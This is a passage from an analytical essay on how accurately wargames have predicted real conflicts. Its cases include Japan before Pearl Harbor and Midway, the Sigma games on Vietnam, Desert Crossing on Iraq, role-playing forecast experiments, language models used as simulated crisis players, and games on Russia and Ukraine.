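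According to Inose, the students presented the study to Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his ministers, and the war minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that it was only a desk exercise and that real wars depend on unexpected events. He said Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 but had won. Tojo was right that a game cannot account for everything, but unexpected events can help either side, so they were no reason to disregard the forecast.

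The ministers had little formal reason to act on the study. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, a history of Japan's prewar decisions, says the institute supplied research but did not advise the government. They had also heard much the same from others. The history blog Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) reports similar estimates from the War Ministry and army intelligence. In October, according to Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026), an admiral told a staff conference that Japan would have no merchant shipping capacity left if the war went into a third year. The chief of the naval staff reported that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, saw little chance of success and thought Japan should not fight. Most of the military leaders in the cabinet had similar doubts but did not voice them at council meetings. Tojo became prime minister that month,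 and Japan attacked in December.

In a message published by his office in October 2025, Japanese Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba cited the institute's prediction and asked why the political system had failed to act as a brake. It is a good question, because Japan did not lack accurate forecasts. But the institute's success is weak evidence for gaming as a method. The United States produced about ten times as much steel as Japan, and anyone who compared the two countries' industries could have reached the same conclusion about a long war.

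### The Japanese games before Pearl Harbor and Midway

The Japanese navy prepared for Pearl Harbor with games that changed its plan. *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) describes a September 1941 game in which American patrols found the attackers, disrupted both waves of aircraft and sank two Japanese carriers. The planners then changed the route so that the carriers would approach from the north and make a fast run toward Hawaii at night. In the replay, Japan destroyed or badly damaged three American carriers and lost one carrier and 50 aircraft. A game in October revealed a shortage of tankers that would have limited the force to three carriers. The planners found more tankers and eventually sent six carriers.

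The real attack achieved surprise, as the revised game had predicted. But the American carriers were not in port. Japan's carrier force lost no ships, and it lost fewer aircraft than in the game.

The games before the battle of Midway have a far worse reputation. Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to seize Midway, an atoll about 1,100 miles northwest of Hawaii, and destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. In early May 1942 his officers, few of whom had had time to study the plan, spent four days gaming it aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, was the chief umpire.

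In the best-known incident, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and gave the bombers nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the number to three, which sank only *Kaga*. When the officers moved on to an operation against New Caledonia and Fiji, *Kaga* was back in play, according to Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). (Hanson says the restored carrier was *Akagi*, but by Hanson's own account Ugaki's ruling had already saved that ship.)

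The Japanese naval officer Masataka Chihaya gave another account. In it, the player commanding the American carriers brought them in earlier than expected, attacked from the flank and badly damaged the Japanese carriers. An umpire declared the move "impossible" and removed the threat, despite the player's tearful protests. *H-006-1*, Naval History and Heritage Command's overview of the battle, calls the game's original result remarkably close to what happened. On June 4, dive-bombers from American carriers fatally damaged *Akagi*, *Kaga* and *Soryu* in one morning, and a later attack destroyed the fourth carrier, *Hiryu*.

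No official records of the games survive. The story of the dice comes from a 1951 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, and Masatake Okumiya. Fuchida is an unreliable witness. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from taking off when the American dive-bombers struck, but historians who checked official records found the planes were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender. The book was for Japanese readers critical of their wartime leaders, so its portrait of Ugaki may be unfair.

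Hanson identifies Okumiya as the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, so the book drew on two witnesses to the incident, though the museum's curator, Rob Doane, counts only Fuchida. A second witness makes the story more credible, but Okumiya was hardly impartial either, and no independent account confirms the story.

If the story is true, Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was reasonable. The attackers in the game bombed from high altitude, which rarely worked against moving ships. In the real battle, fourteen B-17 bombers from Midway attacked the carriers and scored no hits, so even the three hits Ugaki allowed were too many. The ruling doesn't show that he thought the carriers were safe from all air attacks. A Japanese officer quoted in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway Interrogation of Japanese Officials* said the carrier force feared dive-bombing most.

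According to a comment on Naval Wargames' *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), the historian Alan Zimm argues that officers could not have rehearsed the next operation without bringing *Kaga* back. Restoring the carrier makes sense for a rehearsal, but it concealed how much the next operation depended on success at Midway. After losing the battle, Japan postponed the attacks on New Caledonia and Fiji and later canceled them.

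The ruling that the American carriers could not have arrived early is much harder to defend. The planners expected the American fleet to stay at Pearl Harbor until the attack on Midway began, and did not know the Americans were reading their coded messages. But ships can leave port early for many reasons, so a serious test of the plan would have allowed for an early arrival.

The game led to a sensible precaution that Rubel leaves out of his account, in which the planners ignored a question about an ambush by American carriers. According to Hanson, Yamamoto asked the question himself, and the carrier force's air officer answered only that they would wipe the enemy out. Yamamoto then ordered Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to keep half of his torpedo planes ready to attack ships. On June 4 Nagumo had such a reserve, but at 7:15 a.m. he ordered its torpedoes replaced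 with bombs for a second strike on Midway. Isom notes that a Japanese search plane found the American fleet less than 15 minutes later.

### Counting the misses

Judged only on who would win, these games have a mixed record. The Total War Research Institute correctly predicted who would win the war, and the revised Pearl Harbor game correctly predicted that the raid would succeed. The Midway games were wrong. The Kiev game was right about Galicia but wrong about East Prussia, where it ended with the Russians advancing. Neither of the 1905 games can be scored, because the wars in their scenarios never happened.

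Even this record leaves out games that match no famous event. In February 1942, for example, the Japanese navy gamed an offensive against the British in India. The results were poor, and the idea soon faded. Few histories of wargaming discuss that game at length, and nobody can know whether a real offensive would have gone as badly.

The popular versions of these stories also tend to make the games look more accurate than they were. Britain's handbook presents an assumption in the scenario as a prediction. The Tannenberg story describes a game about a Russian invasion, but the actual game was about a German attack. In the Midway game, high-altitude bombers sank carriers, but in the battle those bombers missed and dive-bombers did the damage.

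The clearest successes depended on what analysts could measure without a game, such as distances across the Pacific and Japan's industrial weakness. Many of the worst errors concerned the enemy's choices, including when Germany would enter Belgium, where it would send its reserves and when the American carriers would leave port. Players are supposed to make those choices, but in these cases the organizers or umpires had made them, and the same problem recurs in later games. The Pearl Harbor game of September 1941 worked better because the officers playing the Americans were allowed to find the Japanese fleet, and the planners changed its route after they found it.

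## Role-played political crises and the accuracy of their players

Players in a political-military game make more of the enemy's choices than players did in many of the prewar map games. Each team plays a government, and the game mainly produces a record of what each team decided and why, with only rough estimates of battle losses.

*To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion, describes how the Pentagon ran role-played political crises in the 1960s. Players took turns much as in a map game, but without dice or model tanks. Each team sent its political and military actions to a control team of experts, who judged the likely results, moved the calendar forward and wrote a new scenario.

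Suppose Southland sinks a Northland patrol boat. Northland's team bombs a Southland port and offers to talk. Control, the umpiring team, tells Southland's players that the port is burning and that foreign newspapers support Southland. The players refuse the talks and attack another boat. Their refusal is a forecast of what Southland would do. The fire and the newspapers' support are control's forecast, made without a table of odds. Rubel thought this kind of free umpiring could not show who would win, but the game can still be right or wrong about how a government would behave.

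### The Sigma games on Vietnam

In early 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas whom North Vietnam supplied and directed. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of planning, argued that a credible threat to bomb the North would make its leaders call off the guerrillas, because the North now had factories to lose. The Pentagon's Joint Staff tested this idea in two games that year, part of a series called Sigma that ran from 1962 to 1967.

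Ford, one of the CIA players in the April game, Sigma I-64, describes it in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The participants were mostly mid-ranking officers and officials. The Blue team, which played the United States and South Vietnam, bombed the North. The North took heavy damage but kept increasing its military pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either expand the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

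Much more senior people played Sigma II-64 in September, including National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, Air Force chief Curtis LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, says Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team, while others list him on the American one. Bombing again failed to stop the North, and the game ended in a stalemate.

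The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and increased it gradually, much as Blue had in the games. North Vietnam sent more troops south. American forces left in 1973, and the North conquered the South two years later. The games were right that gradual bombing would not make the North give up, which was the main question.

The games also did better than the official forecast. In October 1964, after both games, the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that gradually increasing air attacks would probably make the North suspend its military attacks in the South for a while. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. However, people who knew Vietnam could reach the games' conclusion without playing one. In early 1964, a small group of government analysts under Robert Johnson of the State Department studied Rostow's idea for about two weeks and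 also concluded that the North would respond to bombing by escalating.

The games owe much of their fame to more specific predictions. In Sigma II-64, the player acting as president sent Marines to South Vietnam on February 26, 1965, and real Marines landed on March 8. The match is less impressive because several of the players were helping to plan the real war, so they were partly forecasting their own decisions, which is much easier than forecasting an enemy's. Ford reports that officials at a White House meeting on September 7, 1964, had already agreed that air attacks were inevitable and would probably have to begin early in the new year.

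Another famous prediction is that the United States would need 500,000 troops in South Vietnam. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), a blog post, quotes the historian H. R. McMaster as saying that the game ended with that many troops there after five years of fighting. The United States actually had close to 500,000 there by the end of 1967. But the Hoover panel heard that a Sigma game usually covered only two to four months of game time, and Ford's account of the April game doesn't mention the figure. A CIA player who criticized American policy after Sigma II-64 discussed sending up to five divisions, a far smaller force. The 500,000 figure deserves some caution because it may come from a projection beyond the end of play.

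The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting massive opposition to the war at home. Sigma I-64's final report warned that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public. But a few days after the game, Ford and another CIA player complained that the game had "seriously underestimated" the influence of public opinion. In 1966 the control team was still telling the American team that public opinion might matter more than the players had assumed.

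The games also got things wrong, which their admirers rarely mention. In Sigma I-64's scenario, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in July 1964 and impressed the United Nations with a speech in fluent English, but he never made such a trip. In the 1965 game, according to Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's wargaming program, bombing brought China into the war. China did send engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam, but its army never fought American ground forces there as it had in Korea. The premise of a 1966 game was that famine would push North Vietnam to wind down its war effort, which did not happen.

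LeMay thought the April game was rigged. At the Hoover panel, the historian Mark Moyar objected more carefully that the games mostly tested gradual pressure, not the heavy bombing that the Joint Chiefs wanted or an invasion of the North. He notes that North Vietnam agreed to a peace deal after much heavier bombing in 1972, but that deal let its troops stay in the South, so it is weak evidence that heavy bombing would have won the war in 1965. Moyar is right that the games can't show whether a heavier attack would have worked, because the control team decided how much punishment the North could take. But the United States adopted roughly the strategy that the games tested, so their forecast of that strategy can be compared with what happened.

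Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, stress that the games kept producing the same result despite changes in scenario, rules and players, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the games were not ten independent forecasts, because the same Pentagon office ran the series and experts with similar views could shape each game. Schneider told the panel that the organizers had mostly guessed in the right direction about the Viet Cong's will to fight, and that 200 more runs might have ended very differently.

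The results had little effect on policy. Under Secretary of State George Ball asked why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they would not work, and apparently got no answer. According to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma II 65 Final Report*, the second game of 1965 ran from July 26 to 30. President Johnson announced a large increase in troops on July 28, before the game ended.

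### Desert Crossing and Iraq after Saddam Hussein

In the late 1990s General Anthony Zinni, who led US Central Command, had a plan to defeat Iraq's army but none for running the country afterward. In June 1999 the command presented a draft plan, called Desert Crossing, to more than 70 people from the military, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies. Most writers call this a wargame, but the Hoover Institution describes it as a three-day seminar in which participants discussed the plan, and apparently nobody played the Iraqi factions.

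*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarizes the declassified report on the event. Readers can compare the report with what happened after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

| The 1999 report | Iraq from 2003 |
|---|---|
| Rival groups might compete for power and split the country along religious or ethnic lines | Right. Sunni and Shia groups fought a civil war that was at its worst in 2006 and 2007 |
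| A change of regime might antagonize aggressive neighbors | Largely right. Iran armed Shia militias that attacked American troops |
| Restoring order might not be enough if the new government seemed weak or subservient to outsiders | Largely right. Many Iraqis saw the early governments as American creations |
| Creating a democratic government was not feasible | Mostly wrong. Iraq elected a parliament in 2005 and has held elections since, despite violence and corruption |
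| The United States would not intervene without coalition support, except in an emergency such as the use of weapons of mass destruction | Doubtful. It invaded without such an emergency, but Britain and a few other countries sent troops |

The report was right about the general danger, and many officials in 2003 were far more optimistic. But most of its warnings were only about what might happen, so their accuracy is hard to judge. They were also not very original, since fear that Iraq would break up was one reason the United States did not march on Baghdad in 1991.

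Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, about 240,000 more than Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved for the real invasion. In CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*, Thomas Blanton, director of the archive that published the report, says the report suggests Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops. The seminar can't establish this. Its participants expected trouble with a large force, but the war didn't test that expectation because the United States sent a much smaller force.

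Zinni said in 2004 that the first meeting had revealed every problem that later occurred. When he called Central Command before the invasion and suggested reviving the plan, the staff told him they had never heard of it. But an Air Force general involved in the planning said that planners had considered the 1999 conclusions and rejected them because they required too many armored divisions.

### How often role players are right

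Sigma and Desert Crossing became famous because they resembled later wars, so they can't show how often such games are right. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, collected better evidence by testing people in many runs of the same conflicts.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, tested forecasts of decisions in six real conflicts, with the names disguised. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by artists who had occupied a museum. Some participants, mostly students, read a short description of a conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely from a list. Others each took the role of someone in the conflict, read the same description, and negotiated with the other role players. Green counted their decision as the forecast. The 933 role players produced 158 forecasts, 64% of which matched the real decision. Students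 who only read the description were right 28% of the time. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, made 99 forecasts, of which 37% were right.

Green and the American forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong later added more conflicts, including a dispute between two countries over river water, and tried other methods. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) found that experts were hardly better than students, and that experts with more experience did no better than those with less. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were, and noted how each had ended. In *Role Thinking* (2011), people imagined themselves in each side's position but did not act it out.

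| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 8 | 28% |
| Students' judgment | 8 | 29% |
| Experts' judgment | 8 | 32% |
| Experts imagining each role | 9 | 31% |
| Students imagining each role | 9 | 33% |
| Game theorists | 6 | 37% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 8 | 46% |
| Students acting out the roles | 6 | 64% |
| Students acting out the roles | 8 | 62% |
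| Students acting out the roles | 9 | 60% |

The gap between imagining the roles and acting them out is the most useful result here, because it suggests that the benefit comes from responding to other people. One person thinking alone has trouble predicting that an offer will provoke a refusal and then a threat. If the finding applies to wars, a seminar like Desert Crossing loses most of the advantage of gaming. The Sigma games kept more of it because a separate team played the North, though the teams exchanged written messages through the control team instead of negotiating face to face.

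There are good reasons to doubt that role players would predict wars this well. Nine conflicts is a small sample, however many times people act them out, because 30 groups playing the same nurses' dispute will tend to make the same mistake. If accuracy varied between conflicts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for example, an average over eight conflicts would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The true figure could then be anywhere from about 40%, which is still better than guessing, to about 80%.

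The list of possible decisions also made the task easier than a real forecast, because the researchers knew the right answer and included it. In a real crisis nobody can supply such a list, and the outcome may be one that no player considered. The list also left out timing and scale, so a war next week and a war next year could count as the same answer.

The researchers did not choose the conflicts at random. If they tended to pick disputes with surprising outcomes, people who relied on common sense would do unusually badly. Most of the conflicts were labor or business disputes, and none of the first eight was a war. Students may have a much better idea of how an angry employee behaves than of how a dictator behaves after losing an army.

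Structured analogies are a cheaper alternative to role playing. When experts could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of their forecasts were right. A government with such experts might get forecasts almost as accurate as role playing's by giving them a form to fill in. Role playing seems better for a conflict with no close precedent, but nobody has run a comparable test on a large set of wars.

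### Language models as players

Schneider and Ganz estimate that each Sigma game, which used human players, took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. A large language model can play both sides in minutes, so researchers can repeat a crisis hundreds of times.

The first well-known experiments used language models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models. In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary countries over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, but rarely used nuclear weapons.

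*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models simulating teams of players responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive and differed significantly from the experts on particular actions.

Later work found large differences between models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. An analyst who used only one of these models could therefore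 mistake its tendencies for features of the crisis.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three newer models played 21 nuclear crises against each other. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed such results on the models' training texts, which in their view contain much about threats, deterrence and the logic of nuclear war, and relatively little about calming a crisis.

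In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest instead that AI models escalate because of the goals a game gives them rather than their dispositions. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they demonstrated nuclear weapons without attacking and avoided war. When one country, Red, was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

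League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. If nuclear war breaks out in half of all games, for instance, three games in a row will avoid it one time in eight by luck. Payne also gave the models goals and a menu of actions, while League and Dawson's players at first had no assigned goals and could write any move they liked. A menu that lists nuclear strikes may encourage a player to use them.

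Both explanations could also be true. A model may have learned from its training text that a country determined to win a border dispute should threaten nuclear war, but act on this only when instructed to win. To separate the causes, researchers could create four versions of one crisis, with or without an assigned goal and with or without a menu of options, and run each version 50 times with several models. League and Dawson call for roughly this kind of research program, with controlled games and enough runs for statistical analysis.

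Even a complete answer would not show whether models predict real wars. Most of these studies measure how models behave, and Lamparth and colleagues measured how closely models match human players, who can also be wrong. League and Dawson note that games push people toward action in a way that real life doesn't, so a model that imitated human players perfectly would copy this fault. Officials in charge during a real crisis also have more to lose than players do, including their lives.

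A few researchers have tried hindcasts. In *War and Peace* (2023), Hua and colleagues had models play the countries involved in the two world wars and in wars between ancient Chinese states, and compared the resulting alliances, mobilizations and declarations of war with the historical ones. They disguised the countries' names because the models had read about these wars in training. But a model that reads about an assassinated heir, an ultimatum to a small neighbor, and two rival alliances will probably recognize July 1914, and can then write down what happened next. Green's students rarely recognized the conflicts they role-played, but a model might, because Green and Armstrong published the conflicts along with the answers.

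A fairer test would use crises that began after a model's training data ended, such as the 2026 war with Iran for an older model. Researchers would have to keep the model from searching the news and give it only information from before the outcome. For crises that are still unfolding, they could record its forecasts in advance and compare them with those of human role players and experts using analogies. About 40 crises would usually be enough to distinguish a method that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 30%.

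## Games about Russia compared with the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

A team at the US Marine Corps University wargamed a Russian invasion of Ukraine in the two weeks before Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, which gave wargamers a rare chance to compare a game with the real war. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, had also spent years gaming a Russian attack on the Baltic states. Most experts who used no game also expected Russia to do well, and have argued ever since about what they got wrong and why.

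### The game played before the invasion

The university uses games like this one to teach officers about large operations. Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) explain in *The Wargame Before the War* that one of them ran the game while the other two played the Russian and Ukrainian forces. The game took four days, and each turn represented one day of war. Their article doesn't describe how the umpires settled each clash, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the players' decisions from those of the rules.

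The Russian side hoped for a quick surrender. It used only a fraction of its firepower and spared Ukraine's four regional headquarters, so that commanders could still tell their troops to give up if the government collapsed. It aimed its first missiles and aircraft at Ukraine's air force and air defenses, and held back the main ground attack. By the third day it had destroyed nearly all of Ukraine's air force, losing 30 to 40 of its own aircraft.

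The Ukrainian side had 17 to 20 battalions in the Donbas, facing the territory that Russian-led forces had held since 2014. It pulled most of them back toward the Dnieper River and lost at least six on the way. It also sent three brigades out of Kharkiv to attack the flank of a Russian column, and lost the 92nd Mechanized Brigade as a result. When the game ended, Russian troops were nearing Kyiv from the east, starting to surround Kharkiv and fighting around Kherson.

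Lacey and colleagues published their account on March 2 and compared the game with the war's first five days. They called the two "eerily similar" and wrote that the war had not much surprised anyone involved in the game. The table shows how well the game's main events matched the war, judged using later information.

| In the game | First five days of the war | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Russia attacks from Belarus, toward Kharkiv, from the Donbas and from Crimea | Right | Russia gave up the northern attacks by early April |
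| Russia advances fastest from Crimea | Right | Right. Kherson fell in early March |
| Russia holds back firepower in the hope of a surrender | Right | Russia soon bombarded cities much more heavily |
| The defenses north of Kyiv hold | Right | Right |
| Russia bombs for days before its main ground attack | Wrong. Both began together | – |
| Russia virtually destroys Ukraine's air force by day three | Wrong | Wrong. Ukraine's air force kept flying |
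| Russia is only starting to attack west of the Dnieper, toward Kyiv | Wrong. Russia made a major push there at once | The push stalled in the suburbs |
| Ukraine withdraws from the Donbas to the Dnieper | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ukraine loses the 92nd Brigade near Kharkiv | Wrong | Wrong. The brigade helped retake the region in September |
| Russia lands troops from the sea west of the Dnieper | Wrong | Wrong |

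The game deserves little credit for predicting the directions of attack, because Russia had massed its troops in Belarus, near Kharkiv and in Crimea, and newspapers had printed maps of them for weeks. It deserves more credit for predicting that Russia would limit its use of firepower. That restraint surprised many Western observers, and the players arrived at it by asking how a Russian commander might get a quick surrender.

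An outside assessor would disagree most with Lacey and colleagues about the Donbas. They counted early reports of Ukrainian units leaving the front there with heavy losses as a match. But Ukraine never withdrew to the Dnieper, and it held the town of Avdiivka, on the old front line, until February 2024. They also claimed a match at Kharkiv, although the real defenders stayed in the city and the defenders in the game marched out. The players decided only afterward that marching out had been a mistake.

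The paper openly reported the error about the air force and explained that Russia had launched about as many strikes on the first day as in the game, but had spread them over too many kinds of target. This is a good explanation, but the forecast was still wrong, and the error affected other results because Russian ground troops in the game advanced under uncontested skies, which the real troops never did.

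Lacey and colleagues also wrote that almost everything in the war up to that point had either happened in the game or come up in the players' discussions. Like Nimitz's remark about the Pacific War, this claim leaves out everything the players discussed that never happened.

The paper also judged the war too early, after only five days. It predicted that Russia's greater strength would eventually prevail and that the army would "renew its advance with grim determination." Within five weeks, Russia had withdrawn from the whole north of the country. The prediction was partly right, because Russia did renew its advance in the east, where it took Mariupol in May and the last city in the Luhansk region in early July.

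### The second game, about a long war

As the war entered its second month, the team reopened the game with three-month turns so that it could cover a year. *Wargaming a Long War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022) describes a larger group of advisers than before, including two experts on Russian decision-making and a retired Ukrainian colonel. The team began by assuming that Russia would wear down Ukraine's army within four months and occupy the country, and wanted to study the resistance that would follow.

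When the designers tried out Russia's options for the summer, however, they found that it didn't have the troops to win. They dropped the occupation and played on with two armies facing each other. It counts in the game's favor that the designers corrected their expectations by playing it, though they had also just updated their figures for Russian losses from public sources.

The new forecast, published on April 4, was for a year of stalemate in which Russia could not take Kyiv or Odesa and Ukraine could not retake lost ground. It was right about Russia but wrong about Ukraine, which recaptured most of the occupied Kharkiv region in September and the city of Kherson in November. A stalemate followed, but along a different front line.

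Several details were also wrong. The team assumed that the northeastern cities of Sumy and Konotop would fall, but Russian troops were leaving that region when the article appeared. The player acting as Putin ordered an attack toward Odesa, overruling generals who wanted to concentrate on the east, but the real Putin did concentrate there. Ukraine's players again withdrew most of their forces from the Donbas.

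The team correctly forecast heavy vehicle losses to drones, but for the wrong reason. They took reports that Ukraine had more than 50 armed drones and assumed that one in ten would destroy a vehicle each day. That gave 150 vehicles a month, or 1,350 by Christmas, which they thought was probably far too low. They were apparently counting large Turkish drones, which Russian air defenses soon kept away from the front. Most of the drones that went on to destroy huge numbers of vehicles were small, cheap ones that the game had not included.

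### RAND's games on the Baltic states

The best-known games about Russia before the war concerned the NATO members Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) describes a series that RAND ran between summer 2014 and spring 2015. RAND's analysts and American military personnel played both sides. They moved battalions and air squadrons across a map divided into hexagons 10 km wide, and settled battles with tables based partly on Lanchester's equations. The designers scored each unit by its weapons, then adjusted the score for training, supply and other factors.

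With about a week of warning, NATO could bring in light infantry and aircraft, but no tanks. In every game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals, within 36 to 60 hours. NATO's 12 battalions faced 22 Russian ones with far more armor and artillery. The Russian players could pin the infantry in place and drive around it, and NATO's aircraft didn't have enough time to stop them. In further games, about seven NATO brigades, three of them with heavy armor, seemed able to prevent such a rapid defeat.

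Tallinn is about 200 km from the Russian border by road, so reaching it in 60 hours, as in RAND's games, means averaging 80 km a day. Russia's fastest advance in Ukraine, from Crimea toward Mykolaiv, covered about 240 km in five days, or 48 km a day. Some of those troops went roughly 100 km on the first day. Russian forces could therefore have matched the speed in RAND's games at first, but they probably could not have kept it up for another day or two.

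Reaching the outskirts of a capital also proved a poor measure of success. On the second day of the invasion, Russian troops took Hostomel, whose airport is less than 10 km from Kyiv. The attack was on schedule by RAND's measure, but Russia never took Kyiv. Shlapak and Johnson recognized that light infantry can fight well in a city, but they expected Russia to overwhelm the defenders of Riga and Tallinn before NATO could resupply them.

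In mid-2022 a group of RAND's gamers met to compare their work with the war. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, list four main differences:

- **Supply:** The Russian army had trouble supplying itself almost from the start, which raises doubts about a rapid drive to the Baltic capitals.
- **Training and equipment:** Both were worse than expected, and Russia could not do on a large scale what it had done on a small one in Syria and the Donbas.
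- **Planning:** Russia ignored its own planning principles because it expected Ukraine to collapse, whereas the games assumed that it would prepare seriously for a war with NATO.
- **Duration:** The war was far longer than the short campaign that the Kremlin intended, or the harder-fought Russian victories common in the games.

The games may still have been right about the Baltic states. Ukraine had about 209,000 active-duty troops, with tanks, artillery and eight years of experience fighting in the Donbas. The Baltic armies had roughly one light brigade each and much less room to retreat, but Russia would have had to fight NATO's air forces there. The games did not forecast that Russia would attack. In a 2016 article for War on the Rocks, members of the RAND team called an invasion plausible enough to plan for, but did not assume that it was probable.

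The war does test the games' inputs, such as how well a Russian battalion fights and how long it can keep moving before it runs out of fuel. *Can we wargame our way out of war with Russia?* (Zwarts, 2026), a presentation by a NATO wargamer who previously worked at RAND's European branch, argues that combat tables like RAND's overestimated Russian performance, underestimated how many losses Russia would tolerate, and treated NATO as a single force. The first error makes Russia look too strong and the other two make it look too weak, so correcting all three might not change the result much. RAND could find out by replaying the Baltic games with rates of movement and loss measured in Ukraine.

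NATO's unity is another uncertain input. Gentile and colleagues were struck by how energetically its members helped Ukraine, which didn't belong to the alliance. The Independent's *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato suggests Kremlin could ‘achieve goals’* described a game in February 2026 in which Russia seized the Lithuanian town of Marijampole and called it a humanitarian mission. The American side declined to invoke NATO's promise of mutual defense, and Germany hesitated. Because the outcome depended on these political decisions, a better estimate of Russian tank losses would have made little difference.

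### Who expected a quick Russian victory

Episkopos writes in *Why Did Russia's Invasion Fail?* that General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, warned before the war that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The Economist wrote in January 2022 that Russia could perhaps drive to Kyiv as easily as American troops had reached Baghdad in 2003.

For *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) collected 181 reports and articles about the two armies and the likely war. They found that specialists on the Russian military overwhelmingly overrated Russia, dismissed Ukraine's chances and expected a quick, decisive result. Most of the exceptions came from outside this group, including retired officers who had helped train Ukrainian troops.

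Cohen and O'Brien blame the structure of the field, which was small. Its members had similar backgrounds, cited each other and knew much more about Russia than about Ukraine. Much of their funding came from the Pentagon, which gave them little reason to play down the Russian threat. In Cohen and O'Brien's view, they treated an invasion like a large construction project that the side with the most equipment and the best plan could expect to finish on time.

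In a foreword, the historian Hew Strachan lists eight mistaken assumptions, including the three-to-one rule. Russia's active troops outnumbered Ukraine's by 4.3 to one (900,000 to 209,000), which seemed to satisfy the rule, but only about 175,000 were near the border. Britain had direct evidence about Ukraine's army from the officers training it, but Strachan says their reports went into a separate file and never reached the people assessing the likely war.

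Specialists on the Russian military replied that the opening of the invasion had tested a very bad plan. Edmonds (2022), in *Start with the Political*, argues that Putin believed Ukraine would collapse easily and kept the invasion secret even from the troops who were to carry it out, so staffs had little time to prepare and many soldiers were shocked to find themselves at war. In June an article from CNAS (2022), another Washington research organization, called the first plan "lunacy" because it ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises and had no overall commander.

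Cohen and O'Brien answer that Putin did not cause the poor supply system or the tactics that exposed armored columns to ambushes by light infantry. They also find no evidence that Russia's generals objected to attacking in so many places at once. Edmonds concedes much of this, and writes that the political assumptions don't come close to explaining all of the failures. An overly timid air force and poor basic skills were problems with the military itself.

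Russia's performance after April 2022 helps to separate the two explanations. By then Russia knew that Ukraine would fight, had appointed a single overall commander and was attacking on a narrower front close to its own supplies. It did better, but it took months to capture a few cities in the east, far less than most people had expected before the war. The bad plan therefore seems to explain much of the disaster around Kyiv but not the whole overestimate. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had already lost many of its best troops.

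For forecasting, the specialists' defense is as weak as Epstein's was after the Gulf War, because a forecaster has to predict the plan the attacker will actually use. A forecast of what Russia could achieve with a good plan is useful for defending the Baltic states, but the forecaster should state that assumption.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, disputes that there was a consensus. Renz finds that politicians and pundits, more than specialists, promoted the image of a superb Russian army after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Several specialists warned about supply, morale and Ukrainian resistance, and none of the specialists Renz reviewed confidently predicted a Russian victory within days or weeks.

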